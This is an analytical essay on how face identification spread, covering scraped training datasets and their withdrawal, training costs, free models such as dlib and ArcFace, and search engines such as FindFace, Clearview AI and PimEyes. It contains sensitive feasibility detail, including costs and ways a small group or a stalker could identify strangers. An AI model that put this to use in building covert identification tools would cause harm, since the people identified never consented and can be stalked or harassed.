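CASIA-WebFace, a dataset built by Yi and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, shows how a small team could label half a million faces. The team collected 903,304 images of 38,423 people from the film website IMDb, where each celebrity has a page with a main photo and a gallery. The main photo usually shows only that celebrity, so it served as a reference. Gallery photos often show several people, but IMDb tags them with names, so a program only had to decide which of a few named people each face belonged to. It did this by comparing embeddings from an existing face recognition system. The team then checked the results by hand and dropped anyone with fewer than 15 photographs, which left 494,414 images of 10,575 people.

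This sorting ran on an ordinary PC. It also let researchers use one face recognition system to label training data for a better one, and later teams did the same on a larger scale.

In *Deep Face Recognition* (2015), Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman of the University of Oxford complained that recent progress had come mostly from internet giants whose data nobody else could use. Google's training set was almost a thousand times larger than any public one. The Oxford team built VGG-Face to make up for this and promised to give it away. Harvey (2021) describes in *VGG Face* how they collected it. They took the most popular men and women from IMDb's celebrity list, searched Google Images for about 5,000 of them and downloaded 200 pictures of each. Human annotators decided which people had enough good pictures. After removing anyone who also appeared in two standard tests, the team had 2,622 people,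 and the finished set has about a thousand photographs of each.

Harvey found no sign that any of these people had agreed to take part. The licence described the images as free for non-commercial use, although some came from stock photo agencies. The American intelligence agencies' research arm was now helping to pay for face data that anyone could download.

In 2016, Microsoft released *MS-Celeb-1M* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a set of about 10 million images of 100,000 people. Guo, Zhang and colleagues too gave the gap between public data and that of Facebook and Google as a reason. Microsoft supplied the cropped faces, whereas Oxford had supplied only web links. The company had collected about 100 images per person by searching for names on Bing, without checking the results, and Zhu and colleagues estimated that around 50% of the entries were bad. Other researchers published cleaned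 versions, including MS1MV2, the 5.8-million-image set used to train ArcFace.

The million-distractor test at the University of Washington led to another training set. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues had found that entrants trained on between 240,000 and 500 million photographs, which made it hard to tell whether a good result came from the method or from the amount of data. *Level Playing Field for Million Scale Face Recognition* (2017) describes a common training set, built from Flickr photographs that their owners had shared under Creative Commons licences. Sixty computers found 40 million faces in 130,154 accounts, and the final set has 4.7 million faces of 672,000 people. These were mostly ordinary Flickr users and their friends and families, with about seven pictures each.

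WebFace260M followed in 2021, from Tsinghua University, Imperial College London and a company called XForwardAI. Zhu and colleagues gathered 4 million celebrity names and downloaded 260 million faces. An earlier project had needed 50 annotators for a month to clean 1.7 million images. Zhu and colleagues cleaned their collection with a program and no annotators, which left 42 million faces of 2 million people.

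| Training set | Year | Images | People | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, for DeepFace | 2014 | 4.4 million | 4,030 | Private |
| CASIA-WebFace | 2014 | 494,414 | 10,575 | On application |
| Facebook | 2015 | 500 million | 10 million | Private |
| Google, for FaceNet | 2015 | 200 million | 8 million | Private |
| VGG-Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 2,622 | Public, as web links |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 2016 | 10 million | 100,000 | Public until 2019 |
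| MegaFace training set | 2017 | 4.7 million | 672,000 | Public |
| WebFace260M, uncleaned | 2021 | 260 million | 4 million | On application |
| WebFace42M, its cleaned part | 2021 | 42 million | 2 million | On application |

### The lag in data

Outsiders quickly caught up with Facebook's 2014 collection. CASIA-WebFace included more people within months, and Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M had more photographs in 2016. But about half of the entries in MS-Celeb-1M were bad, so by a stricter count outsiders did not catch up until MS1MV2 in 2018, a lag of four years.

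WebFace260M had more photographs than Google's 2015 collection when it appeared six years later, but its cleaned part is about a fifth of the size of Google's set and covers a quarter as many people. By that measure, no public collection that Zhu and colleagues list had matched Google's by 2021.

The lag almost disappears when datasets are compared by what a network can learn from them, which matters more than their size. Parkhi and colleagues trained on 2.6 million images and scored 98.95% on Labeled Faces in the Wild. In the same year, Google's system, trained on 200 million images, scored slightly lower with simple cropping and higher only with Google's private face detector. This fits Google's finding that a tenth of its data brought most of the benefit.

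However, that test was too easy to show the full benefit of extra data. Zhu and colleagues compared networks of the same design on a harder test, with the false match rate set at one in 100,000. The network trained on MS1MV2 missed 9.88% of true matches, while the one trained on WebFace42M missed 2.98%. Differences like this matter when searching billions of photographs. The team's best system came third among 430 entries in NIST's tests.

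The data lag was probably one to two years for a system whose user checks a page of candidates by eye, and about six years for one that has to work at strict thresholds. A small group could skip nearly all the work of collecting the data by downloading what a university or Microsoft had already sorted.

### Withdrawing MS-Celeb-1M

In 2019 researchers and journalists reported that many of the "celebrities" in Microsoft's dataset were fairly ordinary people, and that companies tied to mass surveillance had used the dataset in their research. Microsoft took it down that April and told the Financial Times in June that it had done so "because the research challenge is over".

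Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied what happened next. They chose MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC and Labeled Faces in the Wild. DukeMTMC contains video of people on Duke University's campus, and its creators also withdrew it in April 2019. Labeled Faces in the Wild remained available. In December 2020 they compiled lists of papers that cited these datasets or others derived from them. They sampled a fifth of each list, up to 400 papers. Peng then read the 946 sampled papers and recorded which data or trained model each had used.

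The original MS-Celeb-1M was still available from two file-sharing and archive sites. Five derived datasets containing its images were also available, and 20 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub contained trained models. Papers published in 2020 used the collection in some form 54 times, which suggests about 270 uses across the full list.

| How papers from 2020 in the sample used MS-Celeb-1M | Uses |
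|---|---|
| The original dataset | 11 |
| A derived dataset | 17 |
| A model already trained on it | 26 |

Half of the 26 uses of trained models involved ArcFace models. People who downloaded one of these models got most of the benefit of Microsoft's photographs without having any of them, so deleting the photographs could not affect these users.

The licence did not stop the spread either. It allowed only non-commercial research and barred users from sharing the dataset or anything derived from it. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories with models trained on the data, 18 of which had licences that permit commercial use. They also found online discussions in which programmers said people generally ignore a dataset's licence once they have trained a model on it. They acknowledge that this evidence is anecdotal, but a company would have little reason to publicise a breach.

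Some of the papers from 2020 probably describe work that began before the withdrawal, so the 54 uses may overstate how much work began after it. The study also undercounts use, because it missed derived datasets unknown to the researchers and did not cover use outside published research, where a small group building a private search engine would be.

Researchers were still using the data in October 2026, seven and a half years after its withdrawal. In *How Private is Private?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) combined MS1MV2 with WebFace42M, the MegaFace training set and Glint360K. From the resulting 69.6 million or so images of 3.1 million people, they selected 99,928 for a new test of how well software can disguise faces in photographs to protect privacy. They acknowledge that the people pictured never gave individual consent and that MS1MV2 comes from Microsoft's criticised dataset. They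 published lists of file names instead of the images, but anyone who wants to repeat the work still needs a copy of MS1MV2.

The withdrawal did end the official download, and people then asked on Reddit where else they could find the data. The original's share of recorded uses also fell, from about half before 2020 to a fifth in 2020. Some of that shift would have happened anyway, because the cleaned versions and trained models were more convenient. DukeMTMC's creators were more successful in removing their original, which Peng and colleagues could not find anywhere. But 72 of the 73 recorded uses of DukeMTMC in 2020 came through derived datasets, 63 of them through a single one.

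Microsoft's decision also carried much less moral weight than it could have, because the company never told researchers to stop using the data, and the licence that restricted its use disappeared along with the website. By contrast, when Tiny Images, a general image collection, was withdrawn over offensive labels, its creators asked everyone to stop using it and delete their copies.

How a dataset is first released may matter more than whether it is later withdrawn. Oxford published only links to the VGG-Face photographs, so anyone who downloaded the set later could not get those that had since disappeared from the web. *Face Clustering* (2017) reports that only 2.2 million of the 2.6 million images could be downloaded, and that 1.7 million remained after duplicates were removed. That is still plenty for training, and people who had downloaded the set earlier kept their copies. An application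 process at least tells the owner who has the data, though nearly 400 research groups had applied for WebFace260M by the time Zhu and colleagues published their longer paper. None of these measures recovers copies already made, and Microsoft had left its collection online for about three years.

### Synthetic faces

Artificial photographs could in principle make scraped ones unnecessary. *Do We Really Need to Collect Millions of Faces* (2016) describes an early attempt to train with fewer real photographs. The researchers used software to produce new versions of 495,000 real photographs, with the head turned, the face shape altered or the mouth closed. Training on the real photographs alone gave 95.31% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild. Adding 2.4 million synthetic versions raised this to 98.06%, higher than DeepFace's accuracy after training on 4 million real photographs.

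This made a medium-sized collection work like a large one, but every synthetic picture began as a photograph of a real person. Inventing people from scratch is harder, because a training set needs many convincing pictures of each invented person, who must keep the same identity across poses and lighting. A generator that learns to do this from real photographs still depends on them. The 2016 result is too old, and its test too easy, to show whether training on fully artificial faces can now match training on scraped ones at the strict thresholds a large search requires.

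Better synthetic faces would mainly help developers who want to stay within the law. A small group that doesn't care about consent can still download the scraped collections. If synthetic faces become good enough, restricting real training photographs will hold back even fewer people.

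## Computing cost and downloadable face models

A group with a published method and downloaded photographs still needed computers to train a network. This looked like a serious obstacle in 2015, because Google had trained FaceNet on a cluster of machines for up to 2,000 hours, or nearly 12 weeks. By 2018 a leading model cost roughly $1,500 to train, and most people had no reason to train one because they could download one already trained.

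### What a training run cost

The prices here are based on $3 an hour for each graphics processor, roughly what Amazon charged around 2020 to rent a V100, a data-centre processor.

FaceNet's training cost is the hardest to estimate, because Schroff and colleagues gave the training time but not the number of machines. A cluster of 100 ordinary servers at 50 cents an hour each would have cost $50,000 to $100,000, but the actual cluster may have been several times smaller or larger. Progress slowed sharply after the first 500 hours, so a competitor willing to accept a worse network could have stopped then and saved at least half the money.

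Google trained FaceNet on ordinary processors. Graphics processors suit neural networks much better because they do many simple calculations at once. Hu (2015) listed graphics processors and larger photograph collections as reasons for the recent progress in face recognition.

Deng and colleagues trained ArcFace on four graphics processors. They gave the number of training steps instead of the hours, but the time can be estimated:

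- 180,000 steps of 512 photographs each make about 92 million photographs.
- In a separate test, eight gaming cards processed 800 photographs a second with a network that needs about half as much calculation per face. Four cards with the full network should therefore manage about 200 a second.
- 92 million photographs at 200 a second take about 128 hours, and four processors for 128 hours cost about $1,500.

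Zhu and colleagues reported that eight processors took 233 hours to train a network on all 42 million of their cleaned photographs, and 13 hours to train one on a tenth of them.

The more people such a collection contains, the more memory training takes, because ArcFace compares every training picture with every person. With 2 million people and 1,024 pictures per step, the results of about 2 billion comparisons have to fit in the processors' memory. In *Partial FC*, An, Zhu and colleagues (2020) reduced the memory needed by comparing each picture with the right person and a random sample of the others, often a tenth, redrawn at every step. This let them train on eight RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, a model sold to gamers.

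*Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (An, Deng and colleagues, 2022) reports timings for the method on Zhu's 42 million photographs. Eight V100s processed 3,552 photographs a second, so the usual 20 passes through the collection would take about 66 hours. The full comparison would take 96 hours on the same machine, and it was slightly less accurate.

| Training run | Processors | Hours | Processor-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
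|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, 2015 | Cluster of unstated size | 1,000 to 2,000 | Unknown | Unknown |
| ArcFace, 2018 | 4 | About 128 (estimate) | 512 | $1,500 |
| A tenth of WebFace42M, 2021 | 8 | 13 | 104 | $310 |
| All of WebFace42M, 2021 | 8 | 233 | 1,864 | $5,600 |
| All of WebFace42M with Partial FC, 2022 | 8 | About 66 | 531 | $1,600 |

These prices are for one successful run, but getting a good network takes more than one attempt. Zhu and colleagues also trained two networks on partly cleaned versions of their collection to sort the photographs for the final one, which would bring the total to about $17,000. A group that needed ten full runs would pay $56,000, which most hobbyists could not afford but a start-up with an investor could.

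A larger budget mainly makes training faster. Zhu's team had a cluster of 280 graphics processors, and using 256 of them cut the 233-hour run to nine hours. Total processor-hours rose by only about a quarter. A group with one machine waits about ten days for a result that a developer with such a cluster can get overnight.

Even in 2015, the Russian company NTechLab needed little hardware to train a strong face identification network. Its founder, Artem Kukharenko, had studied computer vision at Moscow State University and raised money from a few investors, according to a report by the news outlet Meduza, partly translated in *Why don't we get the news we need?* (Boykis, 2020). He bought four servers and said that Google used thousands for the same job. Within a couple of months, his developers had collected faces from the social network VKontakte and trained the network that narrowly beat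 FaceNet on one set of photographs in the million-distractor test.

Computing cost therefore probably did not stop small firms after 2015, though it might have stopped an individual for another two or three years. Kukharenko's advantages over a hobbyist were his training, his staff and a social network full of labelled faces.

### What a downloaded model saves

Anyone who downloads a trained model benefits from the photographs, processor-hours and failed attempts behind it, and only has to run it. This costs very little for a small gallery. At ArcFace's speed of 15.4 milliseconds per face, one graphics processor can turn 10 million faces into embeddings in 43 hours. For a web-scale search engine, a free model removes only part of the computing bill. Embedding 3 billion faces at the same speed would take about 12,800 hours and cost $38,500, more than any training run priced in the table. Processing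 faces in large batches is much cheaper. In the Partial FC test, a V100 processed 444 pictures a second during training, which takes more computation than embedding alone, so it could embed 3 billion faces in at most 1,900 hours, for about $5,600. Finding the faces in the photographs costs extra.

A phone can run a smaller network. In 2015, Schroff and colleagues built one that took 30 milliseconds per picture on a phone. It recognized 52% of matching pairs, compared with 89% for their best network, when each wrongly accepted one non-matching pair in a thousand. The gap was narrower by 2021, when Zhu and colleagues tested systems light enough for mobile devices, which had to find, align and compare faces within a tenth of a second on one processor core. The best missed 5.9% of matching pairs when it wrongly accepted one non-matching pair in 100,000, while a large network trained on the same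 photographs missed 1.6%.

### OpenFace, dlib and InsightFace

Carnegie Mellon University's OpenFace, described in a 2016 report, was a free version of Google's method. Its developers trained it on about 500,000 photographs from public collections and released the code and trained models under the Apache licence, which allows commercial use. It scored 92.92% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, well below the 97.35% DeepFace had scored two years earlier. OpenFace gave programmers a complete working system they could examine, but it was poorly suited to finding one stranger among millions of people.

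The programmer Davis King added a much better model to dlib, his free software library, in February 2017. He had trained it on about 3 million photographs, many of them from VGG-Face, and it scored 99.38%. King put the model in the public domain, so a company could build it into a product without asking or paying anyone. A separate free package soon let programmers use it with a few lines of code.

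InsightFace, a non-profit project on GitHub, followed in 2018 with the ArcFace models. Deng and colleagues released the training code, their cleaned photographs, the trained models and the training logs. A user could run a trained model as it was, or train a new one and check its progress against the logs. The code's MIT licence allows commercial use, but the project restricts its trained models to non-commercial research.

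Developers were more cautious with later releases. In 2022, An and colleagues wrote that their models might be used for surveillance, and promised to license the code and models for academic research only. The earlier code had been public for four years by then.

### The lag on Labeled Faces in the Wild

Scores on Labeled Faces in the Wild give the longest record of how far downloadable models trailed closed ones. For each score, the table lists the first closed system to reach it and the first well-known downloadable model to match it, dated by paper or release.

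| Score | Closed system | Downloadable model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.35% | DeepFace, June 2014 | VGG-Face, 98.95%, September 2015 | 15 months |
| 99.15% | Chinese University of Hong Kong, June 2014 | dlib, 99.38%, February 2017 | 32 months |
| 99.47% | Chinese University of Hong Kong, December 2014 | ArcFace, 99.83%, January 2018 | 37 months |
| 99.63% | FaceNet, March 2015 | ArcFace, 99.83%, January 2018 | 34 months |

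The typical lag was therefore between one and three years. A lesser-known release could have matched a score sooner, so these figures are more likely to overstate the lag than to understate it.

The lag also depends on whether the user respects the licence. Parkhi and colleagues at Oxford released the VGG-Face model for non-commercial use. A business that respected the licence had to wait until dlib matched DeepFace, a lag of 32 months instead of 15. The 15-month lag applies to a stalker, who would have ignored the licence.

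### Why the scores mislead near the top

Labeled Faces in the Wild tests a system on 6,000 pairs of photographs. FaceNet scored 99.63%, which is about 22 mistakes, and nearly three years later ArcFace scored 99.83%, which is about 10, or 12 fewer. Because some pairs are mislabelled, a system that made no mistakes would score only about 99.92%.

A bigger problem for face search is that only 3,000 of the pairs show different people. A system could make no false matches on those pairs and still have a false match rate of one in 10,000, which would produce 300,000 wrong matches in a search of a gallery of 3 billion faces.

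Harder tests show differences between models that appear identical on this one. For *Partial FC*, An and colleagues trained the same kind of network on eight public collections. They tested the resulting models on 1.6 million photographs of 242,000 people who were not celebrities, at a false match rate of one in a million.

| Training photographs | Score on Labeled Faces in the Wild | True matches found on the harder test |
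|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace (2014) | 99.5% | 36.8% |
| VGG-Face (2015) | 99.6% | 38.6% |
| MS1MV2 (2018) | 99.8% | 77.7% |
| 12 million photographs from WebFace42M (2021) | 99.8% | 90.6% |

A difference of 0.3 points on the easy test corresponds to 54 points on the harder one. The lag table therefore makes the free models of 2015 to 2017 look more useful for large searches than they were. The networks in this comparison were also trained with methods from 2018 or later, so the original VGG-Face model would probably have scored below 38.6% on the harder test.

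Accuracy on the harder test also differs widely between groups of people. The network trained on CASIA-WebFace found 56% of true matches among white people and 20% among East Asian people. Training on the 12 million newer photographs raised those figures to 94% and 74%. A free model can thus identify one population well and be unreliable for another, and its headline score does not show this difference.

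Free methods have continued to improve on this test. An, Deng and colleagues reached 97.85% in 2022 by training a larger network with a newer design on all 42 million photographs. They warned that their models may still do badly on small or dimly lit faces, which are common in security camera images.

Deng and colleagues ran an even stricter comparison, with about 400 billion pairs and a false match rate of one in a billion. ArcFace found 21% of true matches after training on CASIA-WebFace and 79% after training on MS1MV2. Adding a public collection of Asian celebrity photos to MS1MV2 raised this to 80.5%, about one percentage point below the best competitor on the leaderboard.

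NIST's 2021 verification test provides the most direct comparison with commercial products. Zhu and colleagues' network, trained with ArcFace's published loss, came third behind the companies DeepGlint and VisionLabs.

| Entry | Photographs in uncontrolled settings: matches missed | Border-crossing photographs: matches missed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGlint | 3.01% | 0.84% |
| VisionLabs | 3.06% | 0.64% |
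| Zhu and colleagues | 3.03% | 0.88% |

On photographs taken in uncontrolled settings, the category closest to pictures from the web, the three entries performed almost equally well. On border photographs, Zhu's system missed over a third more matches than VisionLabs's. The results show what skilled developers could achieve with public methods and data, but Zhu's entry was more powerful than the models most people download. The tests also compared pairs of faces and did not include searches of a huge gallery. Commercial developers have kept improving their systems since 2021, so the gap in 2026 could be wider.

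The gap was so small partly because a leading company was helping to close it. Partial FC's code was public, and its lead developer worked at DeepGlint, which held first place in NIST's ranking.

### What free code gave Clearview's founder

Hoan Ton-That, the main founder of Clearview AI, had no background in face recognition. Kashmir Hill, the New York Times reporter who revealed what the company was doing, said in a talk at the University of Virginia's law school that he had dropped out of college at 19 and made Facebook apps, iPhone quizzes and an app called Trump Hair. After moving to New York in 2016, he started reading academic papers on machine learning and image recognition, according to the New York Times article that Boykis quotes.

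Hill attributes Ton-That's leap from phone games to Clearview to open-source technology, and he told her that he "was standing on the shoulders of giants". He got the method for free from the papers, and a small company could afford the necessary computing. He was also willing to release a kind of tool that, according to Hill, Google and Facebook had developed but judged too dangerous to share.

In 2016 and 2017, Ton-That could choose between the free models OpenFace, VGG-Face and, from February 2017, dlib. Any of them could have produced a convincing demonstration on a few thousand faces, but with billions they would have missed too many people or returned too many lookalikes. He still needed a better model and someone who could train it, as well as money and customers. The investor Peter Thiel supplied some of the money, and Ton-That's partner Richard Schwartz had the contacts that led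 to police departments.

The main thing still missing was a gallery of faces to search. Hill found that Clearview had 3 billion faces by the autumn of 2019, about 70 times as many as the largest cleaned training set released two years later. Public training sets of any size would have been a poor substitute because they contained mostly celebrities, and the police wanted to identify people who were not famous.

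## Face search engines built from public photographs

American police forces could already search for some people who were not famous, using galleries of mugshots and, in many states, driver's licence photographs. Researchers at Georgetown Law estimated that police face recognition affected about half of American adults, more than 117 million people. The galleries left out most children and foreigners, and people with neither a licence nor an arrest record. Members of the public could not run searches.

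Social networks held photographs of nearly everyone else, in many poses and with names attached. By 2015 Facebook also had the method, the computers and the trained models, so the only one of the six inputs it lacked was willingness. A few small firms were willing, and they built their galleries by copying photographs that people had put online.

### What Google and Facebook kept to themselves

Google began postponing a face search product in 2010. The product would have let users photograph someone and then search for that person on the internet, according to ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms*. Google's photo program Picasa could already search for a person's face within a user's own albums. Eric Schmidt, then the chief executive, delayed the new product in response to anger over Buzz, a Google social network that had made public whom its users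 emailed most. That August he told a conference that Google could identify anyone from 14 photographs and that most people had that many on Facebook, as Search Engine Land's *Google CEO Schmidt Fuels Critics With Controversial Privacy Remarks* reported.

By the following spring Google had dropped the product. Schmidt told another conference on 31 May 2011, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it" (Simpson, 2011, *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*). As far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop. The feature belonged to Google Goggles, an app that identified buildings and other objects in photographs. People would have added their own portraits to its database, which makes it much less intrusive than the search engines that start-ups later released.

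One of Schmidt's reasons was that people could use face search for great harm as well as for good. Kashmir Hill of the New York Times, interviewed by Allyn in *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines*, gives the example of a dictator using it. Schmidt also worried that a popular product would lead governments to pass broad laws with unintended consequences, according to *Schmidt* (2011), a news item from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. This worry had as much to do with Google's business as with the public. Spak (2011), in *Google*, reports that Schmidt called building a face database "crossing the creepy line" and predicted that some other company would do it.

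Less than eight weeks after the May conference, Google bought Pittsburgh Pattern Recognition, a face recognition company. Simpson, a consumer advocate, took this as a sign that Schmidt's assurances meant little. Fast Company Middle East concludes instead that Google and Facebook delayed face search by buying small companies that were working on it. Both interpretations could be true. The purchases removed some likely competitors, but nobody can say how long this delayed face search, and the big companies could not buy every competent team.

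Facebook had a working demonstration of face identification by early 2017, which Hill describes in *The Technology Facebook and Google Didn’t Dare Release* (2023). An engineer named Tommer Leyvand sat in a conference room with a smartphone rubber-banded to the brim of his baseball cap. Two seconds after he turned towards a colleague, a robotic voice correctly said the man's name. An employee who had thought it was a joke found it creepy once the phone began naming people.

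Such a device would help people who are blind or who cannot remember faces, but Facebook had reason to be nervous. Its earlier use of face recognition to suggest whom to tag in photographs had led to a 2015 class action in Illinois that eventually cost $650 million. In 2021 its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that naming someone at a dinner party was "hugely controversial" and that the company needed to debate it with the public, according to IAPP. A less flattering explanation, from SiliconANGLE's review of Hill's book (2023), is that Facebook "could afford to bide its time until some other company broke through".

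When Allyn reported on the subject in October 2023, 13 years after the first postponement, neither Google nor Facebook's parent company, Meta, had released a search engine for strangers' faces. But their restraint had stopped protecting the public long before then. Less than five years after Schmidt's statement, anyone in Russia could identify a stranger with an app.

### FindFace

NTechLab, the Moscow company that had narrowly beaten Google on one test with four servers, released FindFace in February 2016. A user uploaded a photograph, and the app looked for the same face among profiles on VKontakte, Russia's most popular social network. A matching profile usually gave a name, a home town and a list of friends, so the user didn't have to find out separately who the person was. The founders told reporters that FindFace gained 500,000 users in its first two months and handled nearly 3 million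 searches.

The Russian photographer Egor Tsvetkov took pictures of strangers on the metro, used FindFace to find many of their profiles, and exhibited his pictures alongside the profile photographs as a warning about privacy. That April, within about two months of the app's public release, members of a Russian message board organised to harass women who had appeared in pornography. They used FindFace to find them and sent the material to the women's friends and relatives.

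NTechLab closed the public service in 2018 and concentrated on selling face recognition to governments and businesses. FindFace gets less attention than its American and Polish successors, but it reached the public first and was probably the cheapest to build. Its developers did not need to search the whole web for faces because one social network, VKontakte, had already gathered the photographs and attached the names. However, FindFace could find only people who used VKontakte.

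### Clearview AI

Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz wanted their start-up, Clearview, to collect photographs of everyone, so it copied them from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, the payment app Venmo and other public websites. The Harvard Gazette's *How facial-recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023) reports that Peter Thiel, an early Facebook investor, put $200,000 into the company in 2017 and that it launched its app the same year.

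Hill told Hendrix (2023), in *Your Face Belongs to Us*, that the founders, who had not planned to sell to the police, approached hotels, property companies and many billionaires. The billionaires were "basically the first people who got to try out the app", so a few rich people with the right contacts could use face search before most of the public knew it existed. One of them, the New York grocery owner John Catsimatidis, later told the New York Times that he used the app in 2018 after seeing his daughter in a restaurant with a man he didn't know. He had a waiter take a picture and soon had the man's name.

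The police became customers partly by chance. Clearview was trying to sell the app to a company that owned many buildings in New York, and the security executive who tested it had worked for the city's police department. He introduced Clearview to his former colleagues. From then on the company spread the app through free trials. To get one, an officer only had to enter an email address on the website or write to Ton-That, and nobody checked whether the app was accurate or whether the officer's department had approved it.

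A detective in Gainesville, Florida, heard about Clearview on a mailing list for financial crime investigators and signed up for a 30-day free trial. He had many unsolved cases with photographs from cash machines and bank counters, and Florida's own system had not identified anyone in them. Hill said in her talk at UVA Law that Clearview gave him one match after another. By January 2020 Clearview claimed that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using the app in the previous year.

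Clearview's gallery explains much of the app's appeal. Officers told Hill that it worked on faces turned away from the camera or partly hidden by a hat or glasses. Better software helped, but a scraped gallery also contains many casual pictures of each person, so it is more likely to include one that resembles the picture from the crime scene. It can also include people who never post pictures of themselves, because they appear in other people's photographs. In an early case for the Department of Homeland Security, investigators had an image of child abuse that showed the abuser's face. Clearview matched it to an Instagram photograph in which the man was standing in the background, and that match led investigators to identify him.

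By Clearview's own count, its gallery grew from 3 billion photographs in the autumn of 2019 to 20 billion by May 2022, 30 billion in 2023 and more than 70 billion now. Hill said on a podcast by the digital rights group EFF that the company reported adding about 75 million images a day. At that rate, it could have collected its 2019 gallery in 40 days. These figures count photographs rather than people, so a gallery 23 times as large does not cover 23 times as many people.

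Clearview runs the search on its own computers, which gives it a good deal of control over its customers. When Hill began asking police officers about the app, the company set an alert on her face. Whenever an officer searched for her, Clearview phoned the officer and told them not to talk to her. The same control would let a company cut off a customer who was stalking someone, but Clearview used it here to keep its existence quiet.

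### PimEyes

PimEyes, one of the world's most powerful face search engines, sells much the same ability to the public. Kowalczyk and Tatina, the two graduates from Wrocław, built it as a hobby. Giorgi Gobronidze, a Georgian academic who met them through one of his students while lecturing in Poland in 2017, called them "brilliant masterminds" but "absolute introverts". He bought the business from a later, anonymous owner in December 2021 and kept most of its small staff. He told The New York Times that he paid for it by selling a seaside villa he had inherited and borrowing from his brother. He did not reveal the price, but it was evidently low enough for a university teacher with family money to afford.

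According to the Harvard Gazette, the gallery held about 2.8 billion faces in 2023. That is close to Clearview's total in 2019. The gallery leaves out social networks, but the photographs it takes from news articles, wedding photographers' pages, review sites, blogs and pornography sites are enough to name many people.

A subscription costs about $30 a month and allows 25 searches a day, which works out to as little as four cents a search. The daily limit would slow down someone who wanted to name everyone at a demonstration, but not someone with a single target. PimEyes tells users to search only for themselves and makes them tick a box to confirm it, but does not check. In 2022 Gobronidze said he would bar users whose activity was "beyond anything logical", such as more than 1,000 searches in a day. PimEyes later blocked searches for children's faces, after Hill wrote about the risks to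 them.

PimEyes was much worse in its early years. Hill first tried it after her reporting on Clearview appeared in January 2020, and she thought it did not work very well and might be a scam. A disproportionate number of the faces it had collected came from pornography sites. By May 2022 it could find her colleagues when they wore masks or sunglasses. The site existed in 2017, but it may not have been able to find nearly anybody until three to five years later. A better model, a larger gallery or both could explain the improvement.

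### Ethical arbitrage or better accuracy?

Hill argues that small firms released face search engines first because large companies could build them but were not prepared to release them. She calls the advantage this gave Clearview "ethical arbitrage", and told an audience at Harvard that the company had made "an ethical breakthrough, not a technological one".

The rival explanation is that face search was not good enough until deep learning improved it after 2014. Schmidt's description of Google's system supports this. According to the Star Tribune, he told a Minnesota audience in late 2011 that the system had a 50% chance of identifying someone photographed face-on if at least 13 pictures of the person were on the internet. Those odds might be good enough for a stalker, who could expect to identify about six out of a dozen such strangers. But they did not apply to most security camera pictures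 or to anyone with few photographs online. Schmidt also did not say how often the system gave a wrong name.

More than willingness seems to have been missing in 2011, because at least one company later tried to fill the gap and failed. In late 2013 an American start-up called FacialNetwork announced NameTag, an app that it said would let people identify strangers through Google Glass, Google's computerised spectacles. Google did not allow face recognition on the device, and the app never caught on. FacialNetwork was willing to release the tool two years before FindFace, but it lacked both the accuracy and the gallery to make it work.

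Better software made face search practical in about 2015, but which companies sold it depended on their willingness rather than their accuracy. Facebook had published DeepFace, held more labelled faces than anyone else, and had engineers who could identify a colleague using a phone mounted on a hat, yet it did not offer the public a search engine for strangers. Microsoft did not offer one either, although it had the most accurate program in parts of NIST's 2018 test. NTechLab released one with a few servers and a few investors.

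The word "ethical" may give the large companies too much credit. Facebook risked offending more than a billion users, and it had enough money to be worth suing. Its Illinois settlement was 3,250 times as large as Thiel's first investment in Clearview. A new company with no reputation and little money can take a legal risk that would be foolish for Facebook, even if the people running both have the same morals. This suggests that with other technologies, too, large companies' caution will not spread to small ones that have much less to lose.

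Hill interviewed many of the scientists who had worked on face recognition over the decades and found that each assumed somebody else would deal with the consequences once it worked. The decision about whether to release it fell to a developer of phone games and two graduates working on a hobby project.

### Students and activists

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected Meta's camera glasses to PimEyes. A few seconds after the wearer looked at someone, that person's details appeared on the wearer's phone. Besides searching for the face, the system found home addresses, phone numbers and the names of relatives from other sources. Reason's *Glasses Equipped with Facial Recognition Are in Our Future* quotes the students' description of it as a combination of "five established technologies". They tried it on people who did not know about the experiment. They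 said they wanted to raise awareness and did not release their code, according to Siegler.

The students rented a model and a gallery from PimEyes for about the price of a restaurant meal, rather than building their own, and connected the parts themselves. Facebook had needed its own engineers and a secret tool for the hat demonstration seven years earlier. The students' version could probably identify more people, since PimEyes searches billions of photographs from all over the world, while Facebook's demonstration among colleagues in a conference room could have worked with a very small gallery.

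Keeping the code private probably protected few people. A stalker can take a photograph with a phone and upload it to PimEyes by hand, which takes about a minute longer. But the glasses make it harder for people to notice that they are being photographed, and make it practical to identify one person after another while walking down a street.

Activists have since used face search to identify police officers. In June 2025 Kyle McDonald, an artist in Los Angeles, published a website that compared a visitor's photograph of an officer with more than 9,000 official portraits of the city's police, which had become public through records requests. The comparison ran on the visitor's own device. PimEyes's gallery is about 300,000 times larger, and free models had been good enough for galleries of a few thousand faces since about 2017. One person with a suitable set of portraits can therefore build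 such a tool without renting a face search company's service.

Dominick Skinner, an activist living in the Netherlands, runs a website that names employees of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. He told reporters in August 2025 that he and his volunteers had identified at least 20 officers who had worn masks during arrests. Masks make officers harder to identify, so the group used AI to generate a picture of the whole face from the visible part, and then ran a face search on that picture.

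This method can identify the wrong person, because the software invents the hidden part of the face and a search may find someone who looks like the invention. In January 2026, after an immigration officer shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis, people asked a chatbot to remove the officer's mask from a video still. The invented face spread online together with a wrong name, and at least two men with that name, neither of them the officer, received abuse. It isn't clear that anyone got the name from a face search, but people readily accepted the generated face as real. Skinner's group said that volunteers checked the results by other means before publishing a name, but no outside body has measured how often they were right.

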